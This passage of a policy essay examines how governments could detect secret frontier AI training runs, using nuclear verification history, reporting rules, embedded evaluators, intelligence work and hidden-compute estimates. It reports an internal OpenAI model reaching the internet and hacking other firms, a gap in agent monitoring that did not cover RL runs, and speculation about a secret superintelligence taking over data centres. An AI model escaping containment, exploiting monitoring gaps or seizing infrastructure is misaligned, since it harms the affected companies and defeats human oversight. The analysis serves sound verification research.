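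Baker expresses "qualified optimism". He argues that verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements. This would require researchers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and states to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The precedents are encouraging. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. Data-centre locations are probably less sensitive.

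The nuclear record is good but limited. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea left the treaty and then built them. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the IAEA offered states a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places. Baker knows of no major failure under this system, but he also knows of no state under it that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material, so it has hardly been tested. In 2021 the IAEA was still checking 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared nuclear activities.

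### Years to find a project that needs months

Slow detection did less harm in the nuclear cases than it could have, because building a bomb took even longer. After nine years, Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Missile deployment was also slow. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's stock of intermediate-range missiles before the treaty.

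A secret AI project would leave investigators less time. Google's first building in Omaha took 29 months from land clearing to operation, so a similar site followed by a three-month training run would take 32 months. A detection delay of about two years, as at Natanz, would be short enough to catch such a project before it finished, but a delay of six years, as at Al Kibar, would be far too long.

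The six delays in the table average about six years. If the chance of discovery stayed constant over time, with that average delay, then

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−time available ÷ average delay)

| Secret project | Time available | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| New site and one training run | 32 months | 36% |
| One run at an existing site | 4 months | 5% |

Investigators would need to cut the average delay to about 14 months to have a 90 percent chance of finding the new site in time. These figures are rough because the sample is tiny and biased. Most of the cases also predate cheap commercial satellite images, which would help investigators find a new building but not a training run at an existing site. Even the Manhattan Project's one-year delay would be too long to catch such a run. Governments would need monitoring in place before the run began, because an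 investigation that started with a rumour would probably finish too late.

Detection methods have also tended to improve only after a failure. Allison and Herzog represent this in a simple model of secret nuclear weapons programmes:

advantage of the hider = ability to hide − ability to detect

In the model, the ability to hide starts at 20 and the ability to detect at 50. These numbers are illustrative, and how they change matters more. The model assumes that commercial technology steadily improves the ability to hide, while governments improve detection in jumps, usually after a crisis. The inspectors' experience in Iraq fits this pattern. They discovered the nuclear programme in 1991, but the IAEA didn't approve the Additional Protocol until 1997, and many states took years longer to accept it. If frontier training kept growing at its present rate, the largest runs would become more than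 15,000 times larger during a similar six-year delay.

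## Domestic regulators and foreign intelligence services compared

A government can catch a secret training run in time only if someone is already watching when it starts. Regulators usually do this at home and can order companies to answer questions, while intelligence services working abroad have to observe activity, intercept communications or recruit informants. These services don't wait for legal grounds in the countries they spy on, since espionage is a crime almost everywhere, as the former CIA officer Mulligan notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026).

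| Signal | Domestic regulator | Foreign intelligence service | Who usually sees more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid records | Can get them from the utility if a law allows it | Has to steal them, or guess the load from images | Regulator |
| Permits | Can read the whole file, if the local office passes it on | Sees what officials publish | Regulator |
| Company filings | Can demand unpublished accounts and chip orders | Sees published accounts and some foreign suppliers' records | Regulator |
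| Cloud logs | Can order the provider to hand them over | Needs a hacker or an insider, unless its own country has power over the provider | Regulator |
| Staff | Can question them openly and protect whistleblowers | Can recruit them secretly | Depends on their loyalties |
| Satellites | Can buy commercial images, or visit | Often has better satellites and trained analysts | Foreign service |
| Intercepted communications | Usually needs a court order and help from the police | Collects them routinely | Foreign service |
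| Spies | Seldom an option | Has people trained to run them | Foreign service |

A domestic regulator does better than a foreign intelligence service wherever somebody keeps records. Cloud logs are the most valuable records because they can show training at a known site, which a satellite can't. But a single intercepted message from a project's leader might reveal the project's purpose, which an electricity bill wouldn't. The regulator's column also applies only if its own government isn't running the project.

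### Legal powers, staff and money

American regulators can use few of these advantages today. No federal law requires developers to tell the government about a training run. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory because it does not rely on any existing law that would allow this.

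Expertise is also scarce. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184. American intelligence agencies had a combined budget of about $106 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, a thousandth of which would exceed the minimum IFP recommended for CAISI. Their spending on foreign AI is secret.

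IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. That seems right when a company would have to lie in answer to a direct question, but fear of legal action doesn't help much if nobody has a duty to ask.

### What developers have to report

These are the main rules that bear on large training runs:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | What the government learns |
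|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has passed the threshold, or will |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster of about 100,000 H100s | Training plans, security measures, test results and cluster locations |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Voluntary | Classified | What a model can do, shortly before its release |

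The revoked American order came closest to a register of large training runs. It covered planned runs as well as finished ones, and it required owners of large clusters to report where the clusters were. A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Twenty separate sites with 5,000 H100s each would have been below that limit. Their owner would still have had to report a training run that used them all, because at 40 percent utilisation it would pass the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. According to IFP, the government began collecting information under the Defense Production Act in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finished it.

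The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and can also give early warning. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market and excludes research on models before they reach it, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, doesn't require anyone to announce a training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the price of a $3 billion data centre. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover,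 or about $1 billion for a company with $35 billion in revenue. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold, if Kaplan's account of their training is right. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Under the June 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The administration reportedly settled the details in early August without publishing them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Developers have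 reason to cooperate, because ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government issued a directive restricting the company's most advanced models.

Six developers made further promises in a September 2026 pact built on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors might come across an undeclared training run, but they are being hired to check model safety, not to look for hidden training.

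### A known site and an unknown model

A company can train a model at a known campus, decline to release it, and use it for its own research. Under most current rules, officials would learn little about this, because the main duties those rules impose begin with a release or an accident. If a company used a model internally for six months and then gave the government 30 days' access before release, officials would have had no access during those six months. If the company never released the model, they might never get access.

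Strong unreleased models are common enough that this isn't a remote possibility. IFP describes an incident in which an OpenAI model, used only inside the company, reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. OpenAI reported it anyway, but a company with something to hide might not. A regulator could also learn about a secret model from the victims of such a hack.

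*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 America's National Security Agency (NSA) urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's cryptography papers that week came from a Claude model it had not released. An official who had tested only the public models could have badly underestimated the company's best system.

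This evidence suggests that a regulator who knows about the site, the chips and the company can still be wrong about the model. It doesn't show that a company concealed a frontier-scale run, since in both cases the company told people what its model had done.

Three bills in Congress would narrow this gap to different degrees. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it seems not to cover models used only internally. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit the inputs to frontier development, presumably including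 computing power. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would by then be 11 times larger.

A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report internal models that show, unprompted, that they can speed up or automate AI research. This is a sensible reporting trigger for the kind of secret progress that *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes, but it depends on the company recognising the behaviour and reporting it.

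### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works inside an AI company can ask about things that no form covers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, whom it compared to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four outside groups, each limited to an agreed scope.

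Access of this kind has already revealed a monitoring gap that a published safety policy would probably not mention. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by two researchers. When they began, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs. The finding concerned agents that might misbehave, but an evaluator who can find out which runs a company monitors can also start to find out which runs exist.

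Whether an evaluator could find secret training depends mainly on what they are allowed to see. Access to a model lets them learn about that model, but with access to the booking system for all the company's chips, they could ask what the largest jobs are and who ordered them. A company could still keep a project off the system it showed, but this would be much harder than leaving a line out of a quarterly report, because its engineers would have to maintain false records in front of colleagues who talk to the evaluators every day.

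Evaluators who work at a company's invitation can't do much if it withdraws the invitation or refuses a request. Government staff with a legal right to be inside the company could do more. IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff in the leading companies, and the SAFE AI Act would make such placements a legal requirement.

### What is known about spying on AI

Intelligence agencies reveal little about their work on foreign AI, so the best public evidence comes from people who think the agencies should do more. Mulligan, giving his own views in the CIA's journal, says that the usual way of telling case officers (the people who recruit and run spies) what information to collect is inadequate for AI. An officer who hasn't been told to look for something may hear it and not realise it's worth reporting. He wants every case officer to have basic training in AI.

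His list of valuable topics includes chip supply chains, export-control evasion and the performance of frontier models. It doesn't include hidden data centres, although a source on any of those topics might know about one. He describes what agencies should do and makes few claims about what they are doing, so his article is weak evidence about their current abilities.

He makes a useful point about recruitment. Many people who work on AI are troubled by it, and some care more about its dangers than about which country wins. He suggests telling such people that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully. Another country's intelligence officers could adapt that pitch to recruit American staff.

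AI also makes spying harder. Cameras with facial recognition can track a case officer all day, and software can search the recordings for suspicious meetings. Language models make it easier for an informant like Curveball to fabricate a detailed, consistent story about a secret laboratory, with photographs to match.

IFP makes more specific recommendations, including that American intelligence agencies find out, without the target's cooperation, where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies would combine information from spies, intercepted communications, satellite images, infrared sensors and chip sales records. IFP compares this to how they track nuclear material and help the IAEA's investigations.

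IFP also recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI collect information from Chinese regulators, the executives and research leaders of Chinese AI laboratories, the laboratories' computer systems and the firms that maintain those systems. A single joint organisation would run this work, and analysts in several agencies would see the raw reports. This could help analysts combine weak signals, since someone who saw reports of both a chip shipment and a researcher's message might connect them. IFP seems to think the agencies don't combine such information well enough now.

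Most of these targets are useful for finding hidden use, which images are least able to reveal. For example, a maintenance firm's staff might know which cluster never has a customer.

### When the company and its government cooperate

Once a government helps hide a training run, the records that make its domestic regulator powerful no longer help anyone else. Foreign governments, including friendly ones, have only what is on the right-hand side of the earlier table. The European Commission could fine an American developer that failed to report a model on the European market, but it would have no obvious way to discover a model that the developer kept in a classified American project.

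The American framework already keeps some information from foreigners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing those models with other governments. Those rules may exist for ordinary security reasons, but they would still make a secret project look less unusual, much as non-disclosure agreements do for buildings.

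Better protection against theft also makes it harder for another country to check that a developer is keeping a promise. IFP wants American agencies to help AI companies separate sensitive information, watch their premises and mislead foreign spies. These measures protect models from thieves, but an analyst abroad could find it difficult to tell whether the guards were protecting a trade secret or a forbidden training run.

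The distinction between the two kinds of observer is also blurring. President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The same task force agreed the auditor deadlines with the six companies. A body backed by intelligence agencies may understand foreign threats better than an ordinary regulator, but it is also used to secrecy and could be slower to tell the public or Congress what it learns from developers.

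### Hiding a programme from the legislature

A government can also keep training secret from its own parliament. Legislators normally control the budget and can summon ministers and executives, but they need some hint of what to ask. When members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed at several hearings in the first week of December 2026, they had months of news reports to work from.

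The June framework shows how little a legislature might know even about an official scheme. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, asks whether a member of Congress could say which models the framework covers. It suggests that officials keep their test questions classified but publish a rough threshold based on computing power or capability. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announces a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information about the framework.

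A classified training programme would be harder still to examine. American law lets a president restrict news of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress. They can object in private, but they can't easily ask an outside expert whether the programme is dangerous or breaks a treaty. The AI Incident Reporting Act would help a little by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents. It wouldn't by itself reveal a programme that had no incidents or that the department didn't know about.

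Foreign spies could therefore learn about a programme before most of the country's elected representatives do. That happened with the Manhattan Project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would use intelligence to stop a rival's project as well as to find it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. They expect that rivals would sabotage such a project, and that the threat of sabotage will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

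A state trying to stop a foreign AI project could begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and in an extreme case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step requires the attacker to know that there is a project worth attacking.

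A small calculation shows how much the theory asks of intelligence services. Let d be the chance that rivals find and disable a secret project in time, G the value of success to the state that starts it, and L the loss if it fails. The project is a bad bet only if

d × L > (1 − d) × G, or d > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter a state that would gain as much from success as it would lose from discovery, rivals need better than a 50 percent chance of discovering the project in time. If the gain would be nine times the loss, the threshold is 90 percent. The nuclear record suggested roughly a 36 percent chance of discovering a new site in time, and a 5 percent chance for a run at an existing site. At 36 percent, the loss would have to be almost twice the gain to deter the state, and at 5 percent, 19 times. A state might fear a loss that large if its rivals would retaliate beyond the project itself, but deterrence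 would then depend on a threat of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect better odds of detection. They think a huge project in the desert would be easy to see from space. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also say that a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

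The first argument works for a single enormous campus but is much weaker for twenty ordinary buildings, or for a state-owned computing fleet that hides training among its normal work. The second is plausible for today's companies, whose staff discuss their work on ordinary software. A closed military project could forbid phones and keep its machines off the internet, but that wouldn't fully protect it. The Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that was also offline.

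False alarms are dangerous as well. Suppose 5 percent of a rival's large data centres host a threatening project. Analysts correctly flag 80 percent of those, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. Only about 30 percent of the flagged sites would then be real targets, because

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

A state that attacked every flagged site would usually hit an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to distinguish threatening projects from consumer services before acting.

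The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide AI projects, if they expect any visible project to be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to encourage openness instead, by giving rivals the leverage to demand inspections, which a state might accept to protect its ordinary data centres. A state could also do both, opening its commercial sites and concealing a military one, so openness at the known sites would not show that it had no others.

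### Treaty partners

A treaty can give foreign observers some of a regulator's powers. The other state has to list its large data centres, and inspectors may be able to visit them and question staff.

Monitoring equipment can't help at undeclared sites, and IFP thinks governments may want an agreement before the equipment is ready for declared ones. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking. This is a demanding role for agencies that, according to IFP, need to improve their intelligence collection on foreign AI.

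They would also have to decide how much to reveal. A satellite image is fairly safe to share, but details in a spy's report might identify the spy. An agency can avoid this risk by giving inspectors an address without explaining where it came from. The host state then has to let the inspectors in or explain why it won't.

Inspections inside the building could also expose trade and military secrets. Both IFP and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector, a trusted system that reads the confidential records and reports only whether the site complies. In IFP's version, the system then wipes its memory. IFP warns that a cheating state might feed the system material designed to fool it, and expects a continuing contest between inspectors and cheaters. No such system is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI.

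Ordinary visits by inspectors would still make intelligence much more useful. In the earlier example of a worldwide search, requiring two signals produced about 11 false alarms. If one secret site were also on the list, inspectors could visit all 12 buildings within weeks and count the chips. A foreign service working alone would have to send spies to each one or wait for another clue.

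## How much computing power could be hidden, and whether it would be enough

Inspectors and spies are unlikely to find every chip, so the important questions are how many a rival could hide and what it could train with them.

### From a thousand chips to a million

This table assumes that a project uses all its chips on one training run for six months, at 40 percent utilisation:

| Capacity (H100e) | Server power | Rough cost | FLOP in six months | Comparison |
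|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | $50 million | 6 × 10²⁴ | Six times the strictest proposed limit |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | $500 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | About one run of GPT-5's estimated size |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | $5 billion | 6 × 10²⁶ | Slightly more than Grok 4's run |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | $50 billion | 6 × 10²⁷ | Twelve runs of Grok 4's size |

The power figures are for actual H100s and exclude cooling. The newest chips would need about a third less power. The costs are based on $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $50,000 per chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,000 each. This is consistent with the $50,000 figure, because servers and networks account for about two-thirds of a site's cost.

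The proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand H100s would take a month.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5's training run, but an outside estimate is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A project with 10,000 H100e could repeat a run of that size in a little over six months. Such a site is near the size at which buildings become hard to pick out, so a capable state could plausibly hide one. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out that July, they now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Matching that in six months would take nearly 800,000 H100e and about a gigawatt, so a state that could hide a run the size of GPT-5's might be unable to hide one this large.

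But some of today's best models may not have needed such large runs. If Jared Kaplan is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16,000 H100e could match the training compute of any of those models in six months. The owners of those chips would still need Anthropic's methods and data to get a similar model.

An open national effort would be far larger than anything in the table. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could gather about 27 million H100e and perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the table's assumptions, those chips would perform only about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so Epoch AI presumably assumes a faster number format than the usual 16-bit one. A hidden project with a million H100e would have less than 4 percent as many chips as the national effort.

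### The experiments before the final run

The table leaves out experiments, which by Epoch AI's estimate took up most of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024. The number of chips a whole project needs is roughly

chips for the project = chips for the final run ÷ final run's share of R&D computing

If the final run needs 10,000 H100e and accounts for half the R&D computing, the project needs 20,000 over the same period. If the final run's share is a quarter, the project needs 40,000, and if it is a tenth, 100,000. A project could use fewer chips by running its experiments one after another, but it would have to stay secret for longer.

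A developer can have far more computing power than its final training run uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final run for DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 chips for about two months. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an estimate that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth $1.63 billion. On those figures, the final run used only about 0.6 percent of the chip-hours available in a year. DeepSeek also trained other models and served customers, so not all the rest was research for V3. Still, investigators who judged the size of its fleet from the final run would have underestimated it by a factor of about 24.

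A project copying an older model can skip many of these experiments, but one trying to overtake everyone can't. Reproducing GPT-5 might therefore take 10,000 to 20,000 H100e in total, while a secret project at today's frontier might need 1.6 million or more.

### How much could China divert before a deal?

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. In July 2026 the group estimated how many chips China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power.

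The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which allows a comparison of the figures that people quote from it:

| Figure | H100e | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the scenario's Chinese branch | About 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
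| Alexander's untraced chips | 3 million | 1.5% |

The median of 1.5 million is "before detection", meaning it doesn't account for the chance that American investigators find the project. In the story, the covert project has 500,000. Scott Alexander's figure of 1.5 percent in Astral Codex Ten is slightly above the group's own interval, so it is better read as a cautious upper figure than a best guess.

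The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion well and that the United States carries out the policies the scenario recommends. The second assumption is more doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought roughly 3 percent of the world's computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the interval, though enforcement was weak then. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because the United States might strongly suspect a project long before it had proof.

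Koopmanschap and Barten get a higher limit by counting chips. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and they think much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too. That leaves roughly a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single owner would need nearly all of these chips to build a cluster that large, but many of them probably belong to ordinary companies that outsiders can't identify.

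An early agreement would leave less computing power to hide. At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100e, so at the same percentages a covert project would have had between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e. If the world's stock grows tenfold before an agreement begins, so does the hidden stock.

Even 500,000 H100e would be hard to house. They would draw 420 MW before cooling if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Splitting them into groups of 5,000 H100e would require a hundred sites. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of discovery, investigators would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators would very probably detect a project of this size even without new technology. It is more confident that they could rule one out by 2040, when the scenario includes lie detectors and ways to inspect AI systems without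 exposing private data.

### Why the group expects it to take more than a decade

The argument rests mainly on how few chips a covert project would have for experiments. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have about 1/200 of that research computing power.

According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, which begins about a year earlier. The scenario's branch about China's covert project seems to imply that the project would reach superintelligence only around 2044. One reader found this baffling and asked why the project should need more than ten years to do one year's work.

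A simple formula, much cruder than the group's own model, shows what the answer depends on:

time for the covert project = time for the leaders × (leaders' chips ÷ hidden chips)ᵃ

The exponent *a* measures how strongly the speed of research depends on chips. With 200 times fewer chips, one year's work takes 200 years if *a* is 1, 14 years if *a* is 0.5, and about 5 years if *a* is 0.3. The claim that it would take more than a decade holds if *a* is above roughly 0.43. Nobody has measured *a* well, because researchers can't easily separate the effect of more chips from the effect of better ideas.

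The factor of 200 may also be too high. The 100 million research chips belong to many companies, which in a race would keep secrets and repeat much of each other's work. If the leading company had a fifth of the chips, the covert project would be behind it by a factor of 40. With *a* at 0.5, it would then need about six years. So the estimate of a decade is reasonable if research depends heavily on chips, but the true figure could easily be half that.

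### When better methods leak out

The formula assumes that the covert project works alone, but the project could also read what everyone else publishes. The AI Futures Project's plan makes this easier because it requires companies to publish all their AI research. This is why the governments in the scenario try to slow improvements in methods.

How much they would have to slow it can be estimated from the figure that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. Suppose the covert project can use every improvement and none of its chips fail. The time until its chips can do as much as all the research chips of 2029 could with the methods of 2029 is

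years = slowdown × ln(research chips in 2029 ÷ hidden chips) ÷ ln 3

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Methods improve at full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5.7 years | 11.3 years | 22.6 years |
| 500,000 | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 19.3 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 2.8 million | 3.3 years | 6.5 years | 13.0 years |

The project would still have to do the year or so of work that separated the leading companies from superintelligence. With 500,000 H100e, it would therefore take "more than a decade" only if governments cut the pace of progress about in half. With the median of 1.5 million, governments would have to cut it somewhat more.

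A critic in the online discussion of the scenario thinks regulation could slow progress in training methods by a factor of two at most. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset that also makes its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle, and by the time it understands the problem, several other companies have copied the idea. He is much more confident that governments can control chips and factories, which are physical objects. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, has accepted part of this. According to a podcast host who interviewed him, he agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because openness won't be enough to discourage companies from looking for better methods.

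The table may also overstate how much published research would help a covert project. Some improvements are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or designs that suit one type of chip. Others work only at a scale that a small project can't reach. A commenter who defends the plan says, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of progress depends on scale. If that is anywhere near right, published research would help much less than the table assumes.

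The threefold rate is uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that at current rates software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient by 2035, or between 2.2-fold and 7.7-fold a year over nine years. A project with 500,000 H100e and full access to the new methods would catch up in about seven years at the low rate and under three at the high one. METR's projection includes AI's help with research, which a slowdown agreement would presumably limit.

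Better methods help most when a developer is aiming for a fixed level of capability. Repeating Grok 4's run in six months takes about 79,000 H100e. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could get the same capability with about 8,800 after two years and 330 after five. Those 330 would draw less than half a megawatt, roughly the university-scale hardware that Alexander worries about. Newer chips would need even less power, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this makes small groups of chips steadily harder to detect. An agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would therefore eventually fail unless it lowered its FLOP limit every year.

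### Do the chips last long enough?

Another objection is that chips wear out. The critic who prefers hardware controls believes most fail after about five years of use, which would ruin a ten-year project that couldn't buy replacements.

Meta's Llama 3.1 training run gives a rough check on how long chips last. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions. If each had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 16 percent of its chips a year, and at that rate 42 percent would survive five years and 17 percent ten. The true loss rate would have been lower, because technicians can fix many faults and some have nothing to do with the chips. If half the interruptions had destroyed a chip, 65 percent would last five years and 42 percent ten. This calculation ignores that old chips may fail faster than new ones, but a hidden project could keep some chips switched off as spares.

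So a covert project that began with 500,000 H100e might have between 90,000 and 210,000 left after ten years. Better methods could make up for this loss. Even a drop to 90,000, a nearly sixfold reduction, would cancel only about a year and a half of progress in methods at full speed, or three years at half speed. Wear would slow the project but not stop it, unless governments also held back progress in methods.

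### If the deal comes late

The group's estimates also depend on when the agreement begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI fully automates coding, a point that AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls "Automated Coder". One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins at that point or later.

A covert project would be easier if the deal began late. The project could start with a copy of a model that already does most of a programmer's work, so it would need fewer people and have fewer potential whistleblowers. It would also have less left to discover. In the simple formula with *a* at 0.5, a project with a two-hundredth of the leaders' chips needs 14 years to do one year of their work. If the leaders were only three months from superintelligence when the deal began, the project would need three and a half years to get there. The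 same share of the world's chips would also be a larger number, because the total keeps growing.

Another reader argues that 1.5 million H100e is too many at any time. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the peak speed of a single H100. If so, the project already has enough hardware for more than a million human-level minds, which could run faster than people and work day and night. An author replied that this supports the plan's approach, because the project would have the hardware but lack the methods, which the agreement restricts. That reply is persuasive only as long as nobody finds those methods. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary by several orders of magnitude, so we can't tell from this comparison how close the project would be to running human-level minds.

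Some critics fear that researchers will discover a far more efficient way to train AI. One argues that they will probably find such a method and publish it, after which limits on giant data centres would achieve little. He would restrict publication and put Chinese and American experts in each other's laboratories. Another participant answered that both governments would then know about the discovery, and each could use it in secret. The authors are open to stricter rules but worry that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers.

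### Would it be safer to get rid of the chips?

If governments can control hardware more easily than ideas, they could also try to shrink the world's supply of hardware. The critic who thinks governments can control physical objects suggests destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He thinks countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the agreement collapsed.

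The AI Futures Project replies that this might be as good as its own plan or better, but that a covert project would matter more. In the 2029 scenario, 100,000 H100e would be a negligible 0.05 percent of the world's computing power. If most of the world's chips had been destroyed, the same hidden cluster might be the largest anywhere and could be decisive. By 2040, its owners might have made their methods 10 to 100 times as efficient, making the cluster worth between 1 million and 10 million H100e by the standards of 2030.

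The critic disagrees, and thinks a secret superintelligence would be more dangerous under *Plan A*, where it could take over existing data centres and robots. In a world with few computers and robots, it would have to build factories before it could do much, and other countries would notice. He also doubts that the United States or China would start a covert project if both were frightened enough of AI to destroy their own chip industries. Another commenter disagrees, because each side would still gain power by having a slightly better model than the other. The critic answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating.

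He puts the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70 percent, and expects other countries to bomb it if they did. He doesn't derive that number, but it is consistent with the nuclear cases. If the average delay before discovery is six years, a rival has about an 81 percent chance of finding a project that takes ten years, but only a 44 percent chance of finding a late-starting one that takes three and a half. Slowing a covert project therefore also makes it much more likely to be found before it finishes.
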